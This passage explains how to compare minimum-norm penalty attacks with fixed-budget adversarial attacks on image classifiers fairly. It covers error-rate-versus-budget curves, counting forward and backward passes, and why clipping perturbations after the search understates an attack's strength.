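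### Comparing a penalty attack with a fixed-budget attack

A penalty attack returns perturbations of many sizes, while a fixed-budget attack normally uses all of ε. Neither average perturbation size nor loss compares the two fairly, because a fixed-budget attack is not designed to minimise size and a minimum-norm penalty attack is not designed to move inputs far past the decision boundary.

Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks can be compared fairly by plotting error rate against perturbation size. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve, because the evaluator can count the successful perturbations no larger than each ε. A fixed-budget attack gives one point per run and needs a search to produce the rest. Comparing models at a single budget can also be misleading. When Scionis and colleagues ranked defences with AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved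 by five places or more.

Two attacks that run the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation. A fair comparison counts forward and backward passes separately and includes every penalty weight, restart and budget tried. Some library versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack compute the gradients of two logits one after the other, which doubles the backward passes per step. If a fixed-budget attack has 1,000 steps to search over ten budgets, it has 100 steps for each.

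Perturbations outside the budget must not count as successes. If a penalty attack fools the model on all five test images with perturbations of size 0.3, 0.45, 0.52, 0.9 and 1.4, its success rate is 100% with no limit and 40% at a budget of 0.5. The evaluator may shrink the perturbation of size 0.52 to fit the budget, but then has to check whether it still fools the model.

Shrinking a perturbation after the search is a poor substitute for enforcing the limit during it, as Shirian and colleagues showed with their cap on single values. When they clipped finished perturbations for a CIFAR-10 network to 16/255, APGD's success rate was 46.7%, against 92.2% when the attack enforced the cap at every step. For FMN the figures were 3.8% and 91.9%. FMN stops as close to the decision boundary as it can, so almost any reduction moves the image back to the correct side. A penalty attack that looks for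 the smallest perturbation has the same weakness, so clipping its results to a limit that it did not enforce during the search would make it look far weaker than it is.
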